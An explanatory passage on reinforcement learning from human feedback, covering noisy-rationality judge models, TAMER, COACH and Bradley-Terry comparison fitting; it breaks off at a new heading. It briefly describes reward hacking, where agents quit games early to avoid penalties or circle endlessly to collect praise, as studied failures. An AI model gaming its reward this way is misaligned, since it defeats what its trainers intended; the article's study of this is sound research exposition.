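# Learning reward functions from human judgements without modelling how people produce them

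## Two ways to read a human judgement

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number, and in the textbook version a designer writes the function that computes it. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that function, so since the 2000s researchers have trained agents on people's judgements of their behaviour. This technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it to train the language models behind chatbots.

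The people who give the feedback, here called judges, make mistakes because they lose concentration, hold false beliefs and give too much weight to whatever they saw last. Some researchers fit a reward function to the judgements with little or no adjustment. Others treat each judgement as evidence about what the judge wants, and argue that interpreting it correctly requires a model of how the judge reached it.

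### Agents, rewards and returns

A robot has to cross a room with a rug in the way. This example simplifies a floor plan, divided into squares, that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses to illustrate its theory. The robot's square is the state, and a move to a neighbouring square is an action. The policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state, and it may involve chance. In this example, the robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −3 for stepping on the rug and 0 for any other move. It can reach the goal in two moves by crossing the rug, or in four by going around it over bare floor.

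To compare the routes, one adds up the rewards along each. Most methods count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total is the return. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a path τ of H steps has the return

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,R(s_h,a_h)$$

where s and a are the state and action at each step. With γ = 0.9 the straight route returns −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 and the detour 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot should walk around the rug. With γ = 0.7 the figures are 4 and 3.43, and it should walk across. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

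The rewards in this example were easy to write because the room contains only a goal and a rug. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give harder examples, such as a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple stand-in often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Christiano and colleagues point out that agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so giving every reward live would take far too much of a person's time. The usual solution is a reward model, a function that is learned from a modest number of judgements and then scores everything the agent does.

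### Kinds of judgement

The simplest judgement is praise or blame for an action or a short stretch of behaviour, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. A numerical rating, say from 1 to 5, allows finer distinctions. In a comparison, the judge sees two behaviours and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes comparison as the most common practice in training language models, often on a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some developers reduce these grades to a plain A or B before training.

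Ratings and comparisons have different weaknesses. A rating has no built-in reference point, so the judge has to keep a private standard steady from one item to the next. Praise and blame have the same problem. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to what they expected of it. A robot that has been performing badly may be praised for a mediocre route, then blamed for the same route a week later, when people expect more. A comparison provides its own baseline but carries little information. Lambert notes that the preferred answer may still be wrong if the other was worse. And if both of the robot's routes end at the goal, the choice between them gives the learner some information about the rug but none about the goal.

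All of these differ from a demonstration, in which the person performs the task. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) distinguishes instructive feedback, which tells the agent what to do, from evaluative feedback, which tells it how well it is doing. A demonstration can rule out more than a judgement can. Someone who walks around the rug to the goal has passed over every other path in the room, including those that never reach the goal. But the person must be able to do the task well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares a person giving feedback to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is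 a separate field, called inverse reinforcement learning, and much of the theory about biased people comes from it.

### The process between preference and judgement

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, have a notation that makes the dispute easy to state. They write the judgement at step i as

$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \ldots, S_i, A_i;\ \Theta^{H})$$

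S and A are the states and actions so far, and Θ^H is the person's preferences, which the learner cannot observe. G is whatever process turns the states, actions and preferences into a judgement, D. It includes what the judge noticed and believed about the situation, how they weighed it, and which button they pressed. The reward model learns only from the judgements, so anything it learns about the preferences has passed through G.

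Direct fitting ignores G or replaces it with a simple fixed formula. The other school writes down an explicit account of G, a model of the judge, and runs it backwards: for each candidate reward r, how probable would these judgements have been? In Bayesian form,

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)\,P(r)$$

where P(r) is how plausible the reward seemed beforehand. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes this as inverting the model to infer rewards from behaviour. Say a judge approves of the robot's walk across the rug. Direct fitting raises the score of walking on rugs. A learner with a model of the judge can also consider that the judge, from that camera angle, took the rug for floor. It gains from this only if its account of the judge is roughly right. When it is not, statisticians speak of misspecification, and the same word applies to a fixed formula that fits people badly.

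### Noisy rationality

By far the most common stand-in for G is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. People choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in value. In the version of Jeon and colleagues, somewhat simplified, a person who faces a set of options C picks option c with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

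The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely, so the choice gives no information about the reward. In the limit of large β, the person always picks the best option, so each choice imposes a hard constraint that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as that of every other option.

With two options, the formula becomes the logistic function of β times the difference in reward. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, the standard choice formula for comparisons. In the rug example, with γ = 0.9, the detour's reward is 1.29 higher than the straight route's. A judge with β = 1 prefers the detour 78 per cent of the time, a judge with β = 0.1 only 53 per cent, and a judge with β = 5 more than 99 per cent.

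In this model, only differences in reward affect the probabilities, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses. Adding 100 to the reward of both routes, for example, leaves every probability unchanged. Doubling all rewards and halving β also changes nothing, so β cannot be separated from the scale of the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore say that researchers cannot estimate β without some judgements made under a reward they already know. Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022).

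### Random and systematic error

Random errors favour no particular kind of behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, state that for such errors to average out, they must be independent across judges and over time, and must centre on a stable preference. The judge with β = 1 meets these conditions. This judge picks the worse route in 22 comparisons out of 100, but over many comparisons the share of votes for the detour settles at 78 per cent, and the logarithm of the odds, 78 to 22, recovers the true gap of about 1.29.

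Systematic errors push judgements in a consistent direction. Suppose the judge would use a discount factor of 0.9 on reflection, but gets impatient when watching clips and uses 0.7. The straight route then looks better to the judge by 0.57, and the judge now picks the detour only 36 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and is given the goal's value of 10, will estimate the penalty for stepping on the rug as 1.14 instead of 3, and another ten thousand comparisons will only narrow the uncertainty around 1.14.

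Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give a more familiar example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline without wanting to. People repeatedly underestimate how long their work will take, and noisy rationality with a fixed β cannot represent such a consistent pattern. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that it treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. Their objection, like the word "error", presupposes that people have true preferences which a judgement can fail to express, an assumption they make openly.

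### A scale of assumptions

Lindner and El-Assady argue that every method of learning from people needs some model of how people give feedback, so "no model" is a matter of degree. The methods can be ranked by how much of the judge's psychology they spell out, but the one that spells out the least assumes the most about the judge.

One way is to treat the judgement as the reward itself. If the judge says +1, the agent receives a reward of 1. This works only if the judge's numbers are consistent and on the right scale, regardless of what the judge expected. TAMER, an early framework for training agents by praise and blame, comes close to this approach.

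A weaker assumption is that the judgement only orders behaviours by reward. If the judge prefers A to B, then A's reward is at least as high as B's, but we can't infer the size of the gap. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this is enough for language models, because picking the best response requires only a correct ranking. The sizes of the gaps do matter when outcomes are uncertain, because expected return averages over the rewards of those outcomes. Read strictly, the assumption also doesn't allow for mistakes, so if a judge prefers A on one day and B on the next, A and B must have equal reward.

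The next approach assumes a fixed choice formula, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which turns fitting a reward into logistic regression on reward differences. The formula allows for mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in reward grows. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each response has a true value, which each judge perceives with a personal distortion before picking the response that looks better. The difference between the two distortions follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. These assumptions are already a simple model of the judge, and replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives a different formula, the Thurstone model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading Bradley-Terry as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

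One can add an error rate to the formula. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + 0.05$$

where σ is the logistic function. Under plain Bradley-Terry a judge practically never prefers a disaster to a success. Here the probability of the right answer stops at 95 per cent however wide the gap, because people press the wrong button at a rate that does not depend on what is on the screen. This is about as far as direct fitting goes.

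Specifying a bias turns the method into a model of the judge. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a systematic way to write biases down. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, given the best available action, and alters one part at a time. Lowering the discount factor produces short-sightedness, sharpening the probabilities of what happens next produces an illusion of control, and changing the reward to weight losses more heavily than gains produces loss aversion. The paper is about how people act, but the impatient judge of the rug shows that the approach also works for judgements. A learner that knows this judge discounts at 0.7 can infer a rug penalty of 3 from the same 36 per cent. Other methods estimate part of the bias together with the reward. *A Descriptive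 and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites one by Gong and Zhang that infers both what people want and what they wrongly believe about how their surroundings behave.

The most flexible approach assumes no particular bias and tries to learn from data how the judge plans. Shah and colleagues treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward and a planning algorithm that turns the reward into actions, and they train a neural network to act as the planner. The two cannot be separated from the data alone, because for any reward there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the person plans close to optimally or the researcher already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

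## Fitting a reward to praise and ratings

The simplest methods of learning from people ignore planning and bias. They predict the signal the judge would give for each action and choose the action with the best prediction. An early and influential example is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2008) tested on Tetris. They extended it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) to tasks that move too fast for a judge to comment on each action.

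### How TAMER works

A person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for praise and another for blame. The agent receives no other reward. Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the signal this judge would give to action a in state s. The agent learns an estimate of it, Ĥ(s, a), by repeating a short loop:

1. It adds up the signals that have arrived since the last time step. The total is h.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with what it had predicted for the judged action, and moves the prediction part of the way towards h.
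3. It predicts the signal for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the experiments Ĥ was a weighted sum of features of the state and action, w · f(s, a). The update in the loop is then a single step of linear regression:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w\cdot f(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a)$$

The bracket holds the prediction error, and the step size α sets how far one signal can shift the weights.

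The robot in front of the rug starts with a prediction of 0 for both walking on and turning left. It happens to walk on, and the judge presses the blame key, so h = −1. If each action has its own feature and α is 0.2, the prediction for walking on falls to −0.2. The next time the robot is there, it turns left, because that action now has the higher prediction. Knox and Stone found that choosing the action with the highest prediction gave all the exploration their tasks needed, because a good judge keeps blaming an unwanted action until another has a higher prediction. The agent needs a different way to choose actions if some good ones are unknown to the judge.

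The agent skips the update when no signal arrives because silence is ambiguous. The judge may have looked away or stopped because the agent already does what they want. If the agent counted silence as a score of zero, its predictions would drift towards zero whenever the judge took a break. Skipping the update is a choice about how to interpret people, and Knox and Stone didn't always make it. In later experiments, described below, they updated the model at every step, with or without a signal.

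TAMER also uses a discount factor of 0, in the terms of the previous section, which is unusual for a method that trains agents over many steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to a late reward. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive judge has already done this. Someone who sees the robot turn into a dead end blames it for the turn because of where it leads, a few steps before the robot gets stuck. The signal therefore already takes the action's consequences into account, and the agent doesn't need to add up future signals as well. Learning a policy then becomes ordinary supervised learning, in which the judge's signals are the labels.

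The agent behaves as the judge wants if, in each state, Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as H, even if its predictions are inaccurate. This helps when the step size is small and training is short, since the predictions may never reach the judge's actual numbers. Knox and Stone also expected those numbers to change, because judges are likely to demand more as the agent improves. They therefore chose learning algorithms that can keep adjusting to new signals.

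### Signals that arrive late

In Tetris the agent makes less than one move per second, so it is clear which move the judge's signal refers to. Mountain Car is a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The agent in this test acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time the judge has pressed a key, it has taken several more actions since the one they meant.

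Knox and Stone handle this with a probability distribution over the judge's delay. They assume that each signal refers to a single action, and they give every recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If x is the delay and p(x) its probability density, an action that lasted from t₂ to t₁ seconds before the signal gets the share

$$c=\int_{t_1}^{t_2} p(x)\,dx$$

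For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a time step ends, the action taken in the last 0.15 seconds gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it, which ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the signal, gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. The agent then adds up the features of these actions, weighted by their shares of the credit, makes one prediction from the sum, and corrects the model's weights in proportion to the same shares.

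Knox and Stone concede that the assumption that feedback targets a single action will sometimes be wrong, but they expect this to do little harm because TAMER already spreads credit over neighbouring actions. TAMER therefore models the judge, but only their reaction time.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, four of them with no background in computer science. They learned nothing about the features or the learning algorithm. Each had two practice runs, and Knox and Stone report the third. By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average, and most judges stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth because they thought the agent couldn't get any better. Knox and Stone set this against published results for agents that learned from the game score:

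| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than any of the other methods, but its performance levelled off, and the best of them scored several thousand times higher. The count of three games excludes the practice runs, during which the judges were also learning. Knox and Stone offer two possible reasons why TAMER stopped improving. First, it updates after every signal with a fixed step size, which has also worked poorly in other Tetris programs. Second, a weighted sum of simple features, such as column heights and the number of holes, may be enough to describe a very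 good policy but not enough to reproduce a person's signals.

The comparison was closer in Mountain Car. Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty attempts, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which received −1 for every time step before the car reached the top. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over three attempts and another to do well over twenty. On average, the TAMER agents beat the three-attempt version throughout. They beat the twenty-attempt version for the first five attempts and were about level with it after that. Agents trained by the five best judges beat both versions consistently, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version. The four judges without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

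In both games, the experimenters told the judges what counted as a good score and measured the agents by the same standard. The results therefore show that people can quickly teach an agent a known goal through praise and blame. They are weaker evidence about cases where only the judge knows what is wanted, which are the cases that motivate learning from people.

### Positive circuits

Treating numerical human feedback as an ordinary reward, and training the agent to collect as much of it as possible over time, often fails because people tend to give more praise than blame, even when the agent performs badly. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris and Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than blame in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Among them were eight people whose Tetris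 agents could not clear ten lines a game. An earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal found the same tendency in 16 of 18 people during the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst.

Suppose a robot stands five steps from its goal and the judge gives +1 for each step towards it. When the robot steps back, the judge gives −0.6, being a little gentler with blame than with praise. The robot can walk to the goal, which ends the session, or it can step forward and back for ever. With discount factor γ, the two options have the returns

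$$R_{\text{path}}=1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4 \qquad R_{\text{loop}}=\frac{1-0.6\,\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

At γ = 0.99 the path is worth about 4.9 and the loop about 20.4, so an agent that maximises return never arrives. At γ = 0.5 the path is worth more, at 1.94 to the loop's 0.93. The loop becomes worth more once γ passes roughly 0.95. To make the path worth more at 0.99, the judge would have to give the final step more than 17 units of praise instead of 1, and with no discounting no finite amount would be enough. The judge still rated every step correctly, and an agent that looks only at the next signal would do exactly what the judge wants.

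Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. To see how common these circuits are, Knox and Stone first ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on each of the 19 reward models that people had trained in Mountain Car, with discount factors from 0 to 1. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99, meaning that the car never reached the top. In all 19 cases the failing agent collected more predicted praise per attempt than the agent with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and each was repeating a loop.

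Those judges had trained agents that looked only at the next signal, and might have behaved differently with an agent that looked ahead. In a further experiment, people recruited online trained a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, and the robot used one of five discount factors from the start. Of these people, 42 produced usable records. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The differences between 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1 were statistically reliable, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. The judges adapted by giving more blame when the discount factor was high. At 0, every judge gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and above most gave more blame than praise. This often failed to prevent positive circuits. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one, including half of those from people who had mostly given blame.

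One could make every signal negative, so that the agent always has an incentive to finish. Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every way of finishing is good. A robot that can also end its session by falling down a hole would learn to do so if the hole were nearer than its goal.

An agent that looks only at the next signal avoids the problem, but it learns what to do in each state and nothing about the purpose, so the judge has to supervise every detail. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore tried to make longer horizons work by hiding the end of the session from the agent. When the robot reaches the goal, it reappears at the start, and the agent treats this as one more step in a task that never finishes. In the example above, the path now earns +1 on every step forever, which at γ = 0.99 is worth 100, compared with 20.4 for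 the loop. More generally, adding a positive constant to every reward encourages the agent to delay finishing a task that ends, but it doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, so a judge's generosity does no harm there.

The remedy worked on the grid. Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. The far-sighted agents had also learned something about the goal. Knox and Stone started each successful agent from ten different squares off its practised route, and 18 of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the practised route, 9 of these 19 found another way, but none of the agents with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

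These agents could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about forty times per step, which is infeasible in a large task. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with a planner that concentrates on squares near the robot, as practical algorithms tend to do. The median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They again attribute this to the surplus of praise. Squares the robot has visited have positive values, while squares it has never considered still have a value of zero, so the robot stays where it is. In 2014 they still recommended looking only at the next signal for practical use.

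Judges who praise more than they blame make a systematic error in the sense of the previous section, because they lean consistently in one direction. The error does no harm if the agent uses the ratings only to rank its available actions, but it does serious harm if the agent adds them up over a task that ends.

### Praise that depends on expectations

The main objection to TAMER is that H(s, a) implies an action in a given state deserves the same signal whatever the agent has been doing lately. Knox and Stone knew that judges' standards might drift, but they treated this as a nuisance that the regression had to track. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that this drift is a regular feature of how people teach and that an algorithm should use it.

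They tested this with a virtual dog. People recruited online had to train it to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The experimenters told each person that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them how such a dog behaved. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the person moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to treats.

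The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. It walked the course three times, and on the first two walks it behaved as its judge had been led to expect. On the third, every dog followed the "alright" route. MacGlashan and colleagues looked at the first step of the third walk, which was the same step from the same square in all three groups.

| How the dog had behaved before | Mean rating of the same step |
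|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. Ratings varied widely within each group, with standard deviations between 20 and 25, so many people went against their group's trend. But the difference between the "bad" group and each of the other two was statistically clear. No function of state and action alone can produce this pattern. A TAMER agent that learned from all three groups would average the ratings, and the result would depend on how many of them came from the "bad" group.

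### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's signals resemble what reinforcement learning theory calls the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here V is the expected return from state s under the agent's current policy π, and Q is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. The advantage is positive if the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative if it is worse.

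In the rug example, the same behaviour can earn different signals depending on what the robot normally does. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking across the rug returned 6 and the detour 7.29. If we treat the choice of route as a single action, crossing the rug has an advantage of +6 for a robot that normally wanders about and never arrives (a return of 0), −1.29 for one that normally takes the detour, and 0 for one that always crosses the rug. The last case would explain why people stop praising good behaviour once it has become a habit.

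The dog experiment only partly fits this account. The advantage is positive after a bad dog and negative after a good one, which matches the ratings. After an alright dog, the step is what the dog always does, so the advantage should be about zero, but the mean rating was −18.3. Those judges may have been comparing the dog with the shortest route, which they had been asked to teach, and losing patience. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that it depends on the policy in the same way as the advantage.

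The algorithm built on this idea is COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no reward model. In a common family of reinforcement learning methods, one component, the actor, holds the policy, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. In COACH the judge takes the critic's place. If θ stands for the parameters of the policy and h for the judge's signal, the update is

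$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,h\,\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)$$

Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the signals equal the advantage, these updates follow the gradient of the expected return, and the policy settles at a local optimum. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applies each signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of past actions, so that one signal can strengthen a whole sequence.

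The two algorithms differ most when praise gets weaker. TAMER adjusts its prediction towards each signal it receives, so praise weaker than the prediction lowers it. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed an example with a small wheeled robot that had a camera. Using many quick presses of the praise key, they taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it once, it drove off. The single press was so much weaker than TAMER's prediction for staying still that this prediction fell below the one for driving. In COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so.

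The robot learned all five tested behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. It learned the three simple ones with TAMER but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. While learning to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball. The other behaviour required reinforcing a long sequence of past actions with one signal, which TAMER doesn't allow. The only trainer was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used the teaching strategies COACH was designed for, so the test is little evidence of how well COACH would work for people who aren't experts.

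COACH can also fail with some kinds of judge. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) consider three things a judge might report: the immediate reward of the step, whether the action matches the policy the judge has in mind (1 or 0), and the action's advantage. They show that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy in the first two cases because it omits the discount factor and so gives distant rewards too much weight. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ to the power of the time step, and they prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. The argument for 1-or-0 feedback assumes that the task never ends, so it does not cover tasks where reaching the goal ends the praise, which is where positive circuits arise.

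They then compared E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that sums discounted rewards, on a ten-by-ten grid with feedback computed from these formulas. E-COACH and Q-learning did well in all three cases. TAMER did well when the feedback indicated whether the action was right, had some difficulty with advantages, and did badly with immediate rewards, as expected of an agent that never looks ahead. The failure on immediate rewards may matter little in practice, since Shah, Halpern and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people don't usually teach that way. The difficulty with advantages is more surprising, because the best action in a state always has the highest advantage. TAMER should therefore cope if its predictions keep up with the changing policy, and the paper mentions other experiments in which it did.

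Both methods later gained neural-network versions that can learn from the raw screen image. Deep TAMER came first, in 2017. With 15 minutes of feedback, it produced an agent that played the Atari game Bowling better than people do. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, compared it with their own Deep COACH in the game Minecraft. Within a few attempts, both learned to walk to a gold block. On a second task, patrolling the edge of a room, Deep COACH learned to keep circling, while Deep TAMER stopped frequently and in some runs permanently forgot what it had learned. The judges were again two of the authors, and each method had only three runs of the patrol task.

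Arumugam and colleagues also acknowledge an advantage of TAMER's approach. Once a regression model has been trained on enough signals, the agent can keep learning from the model without the judge, whereas COACH learns only from the judge's own signals. An agent that needs millions of steps of practice therefore needs a reward model, and its trainers have to find a way to ask for judgements that don't change as the agent improves.

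### Regression on ratings

A numerical rating given after the event is the obvious candidate. The judge looks at a finished piece of behaviour x and gives it a score y, say from 1 to 5, and the reward model r minimises the squared error over all the rated examples:

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i \big(r(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

Fitting a reward model to ratings doesn't require a formula for how people choose between behaviours. If the judges' errors are random, the model's predictions approach the average rating of each behaviour as the data grow. The model also learns how much higher one behaviour is rated than another, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

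But the average rating is only useful if a 4 means the same thing every time. Suppose a strict judge would give the robot's detour a 3 and the walk across the rug a 2, and a lenient judge would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer the detour by one point. If the strict judge rates only detours and the lenient one rates only walks across the rug, the regression assigns a reward of 3 to the detour and 4 to the rug, and the robot walks across the rug. More ratings of the same kind would not correct the error. Subtracting each judge's average score helps if the judges have all seen a similar mix of behaviour, but here it would give both routes a score of zero.

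The virtual dog suggests that the same thing can happen with a single judge whose standards rise as the agent improves. A mediocre attempt from the first week then gets a higher score than a better one from the third, and the reward model learns to give the worse attempt more reward. Having the judge compare the two attempts side by side would avoid this.

Rewards for language models are usually learned from comparisons, and *VRM* (2026) gives the Bradley-Terry model as the typical basis for fitting them. The reward model gives a single score to a complete response, so a chatbot can't collect praise repeatedly within one answer, as the robot could by going in circles on its way to the goal.

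Ratings are still useful when a single score per response isn't enough. A response can be correct but long-winded, or polite but wrong, and a judgement of "better" doesn't show which quality led the rater to prefer it. A multi-objective reward model scores such qualities separately, and developers can fit each score by regression to ratings of that quality. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues for combining this approach with comparisons.

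## Fitting a reward to comparisons

A person whose scoring standards drift can still say which of two attempts is better. Christiano and colleagues based their 2017 method on such comparisons because they found that people could compare attempts consistently much more easily than they could score them. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, but on small problems with hand-designed features. The 2017 method scaled this approach up to deep neural networks, and developers of language models still use its formula to fit their reward models.

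### Three processes at once

The method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a judge, who compares them.
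3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The first clips come from a policy that acts at random. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the reward model wasn't trained on, and the judge compares new clips from those situations. The comparisons become less frequent but continue throughout training.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The judge picked one of the two clips, declared a tie, or said that they couldn't be compared. Judges had instructions to "select the one in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The clip length was a compromise, because a longer clip was more useful for training the reward model per clip but less useful per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips their viewing time grew with the length. Christiano and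 colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in this way.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model predicts a reward r̂ for each step, from what the agent observed, o, and what it did, a. The predicted reward of a clip A is the sum over its steps, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the two sums into a probability:

$$\hat R(A)=\sum_{t}\hat r(o_t^{A},a_t^{A}) \qquad \hat P(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp \hat R(A)}{\exp \hat R(A)+\exp \hat R(B)}=\sigma\big(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)\big)$$

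The sum has no discount factor. Christiano and colleagues say this assumes the judge doesn't care when in the clip something happens, and that one could infer the judge's discounting instead. They compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the judge's answers:

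$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(A,B,\mu)}\Big[\mu_A\log \hat P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log \hat P(B\succ A)\Big]$$

The weights μ record the judge's answer. If the judge picks A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the judge calls a tie, both are one half, and the loss for that pair is lowest when the two clips have equal predicted rewards. The loss omits pairs the judge could not compare.

Suppose the judge prefers A, but the model gives A one unit less reward than B. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is then 27 per cent, and the loss is 1.31. If the model gave A three units more than B, the probability would be 95 per cent and the loss 0.05. The gradient that raises A's reward relative to B's is equal in size to the predicted probability of B being preferred. This is 0.73 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so the model learns most from the comparisons it predicted badly.

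The formula also predicts the result of one comparison from others, even if no judge has made it. Suppose A beats B 73 per cent of the time, and B beats C equally often. The odds in each case are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so each gap in reward is about 1. The gap between A and C is therefore about 2, and the formula predicts that A beats C with probability σ(2), or 88 per cent.

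As the first section noted, comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot determine where zero lies. The rewards of A, B and C could be 2, 1 and 0, or equally 102, 101 and 100. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the comparisons unchanged, provided the clips are equally long. The previous section showed that such a constant can keep an agent going in circles when a task has an end. Christiano and colleagues removed the ends of episodes from their tasks because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals part of the goal. Removing them also made the unknown constant harmless. They then shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread before training the policy.

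### Choosing what to ask

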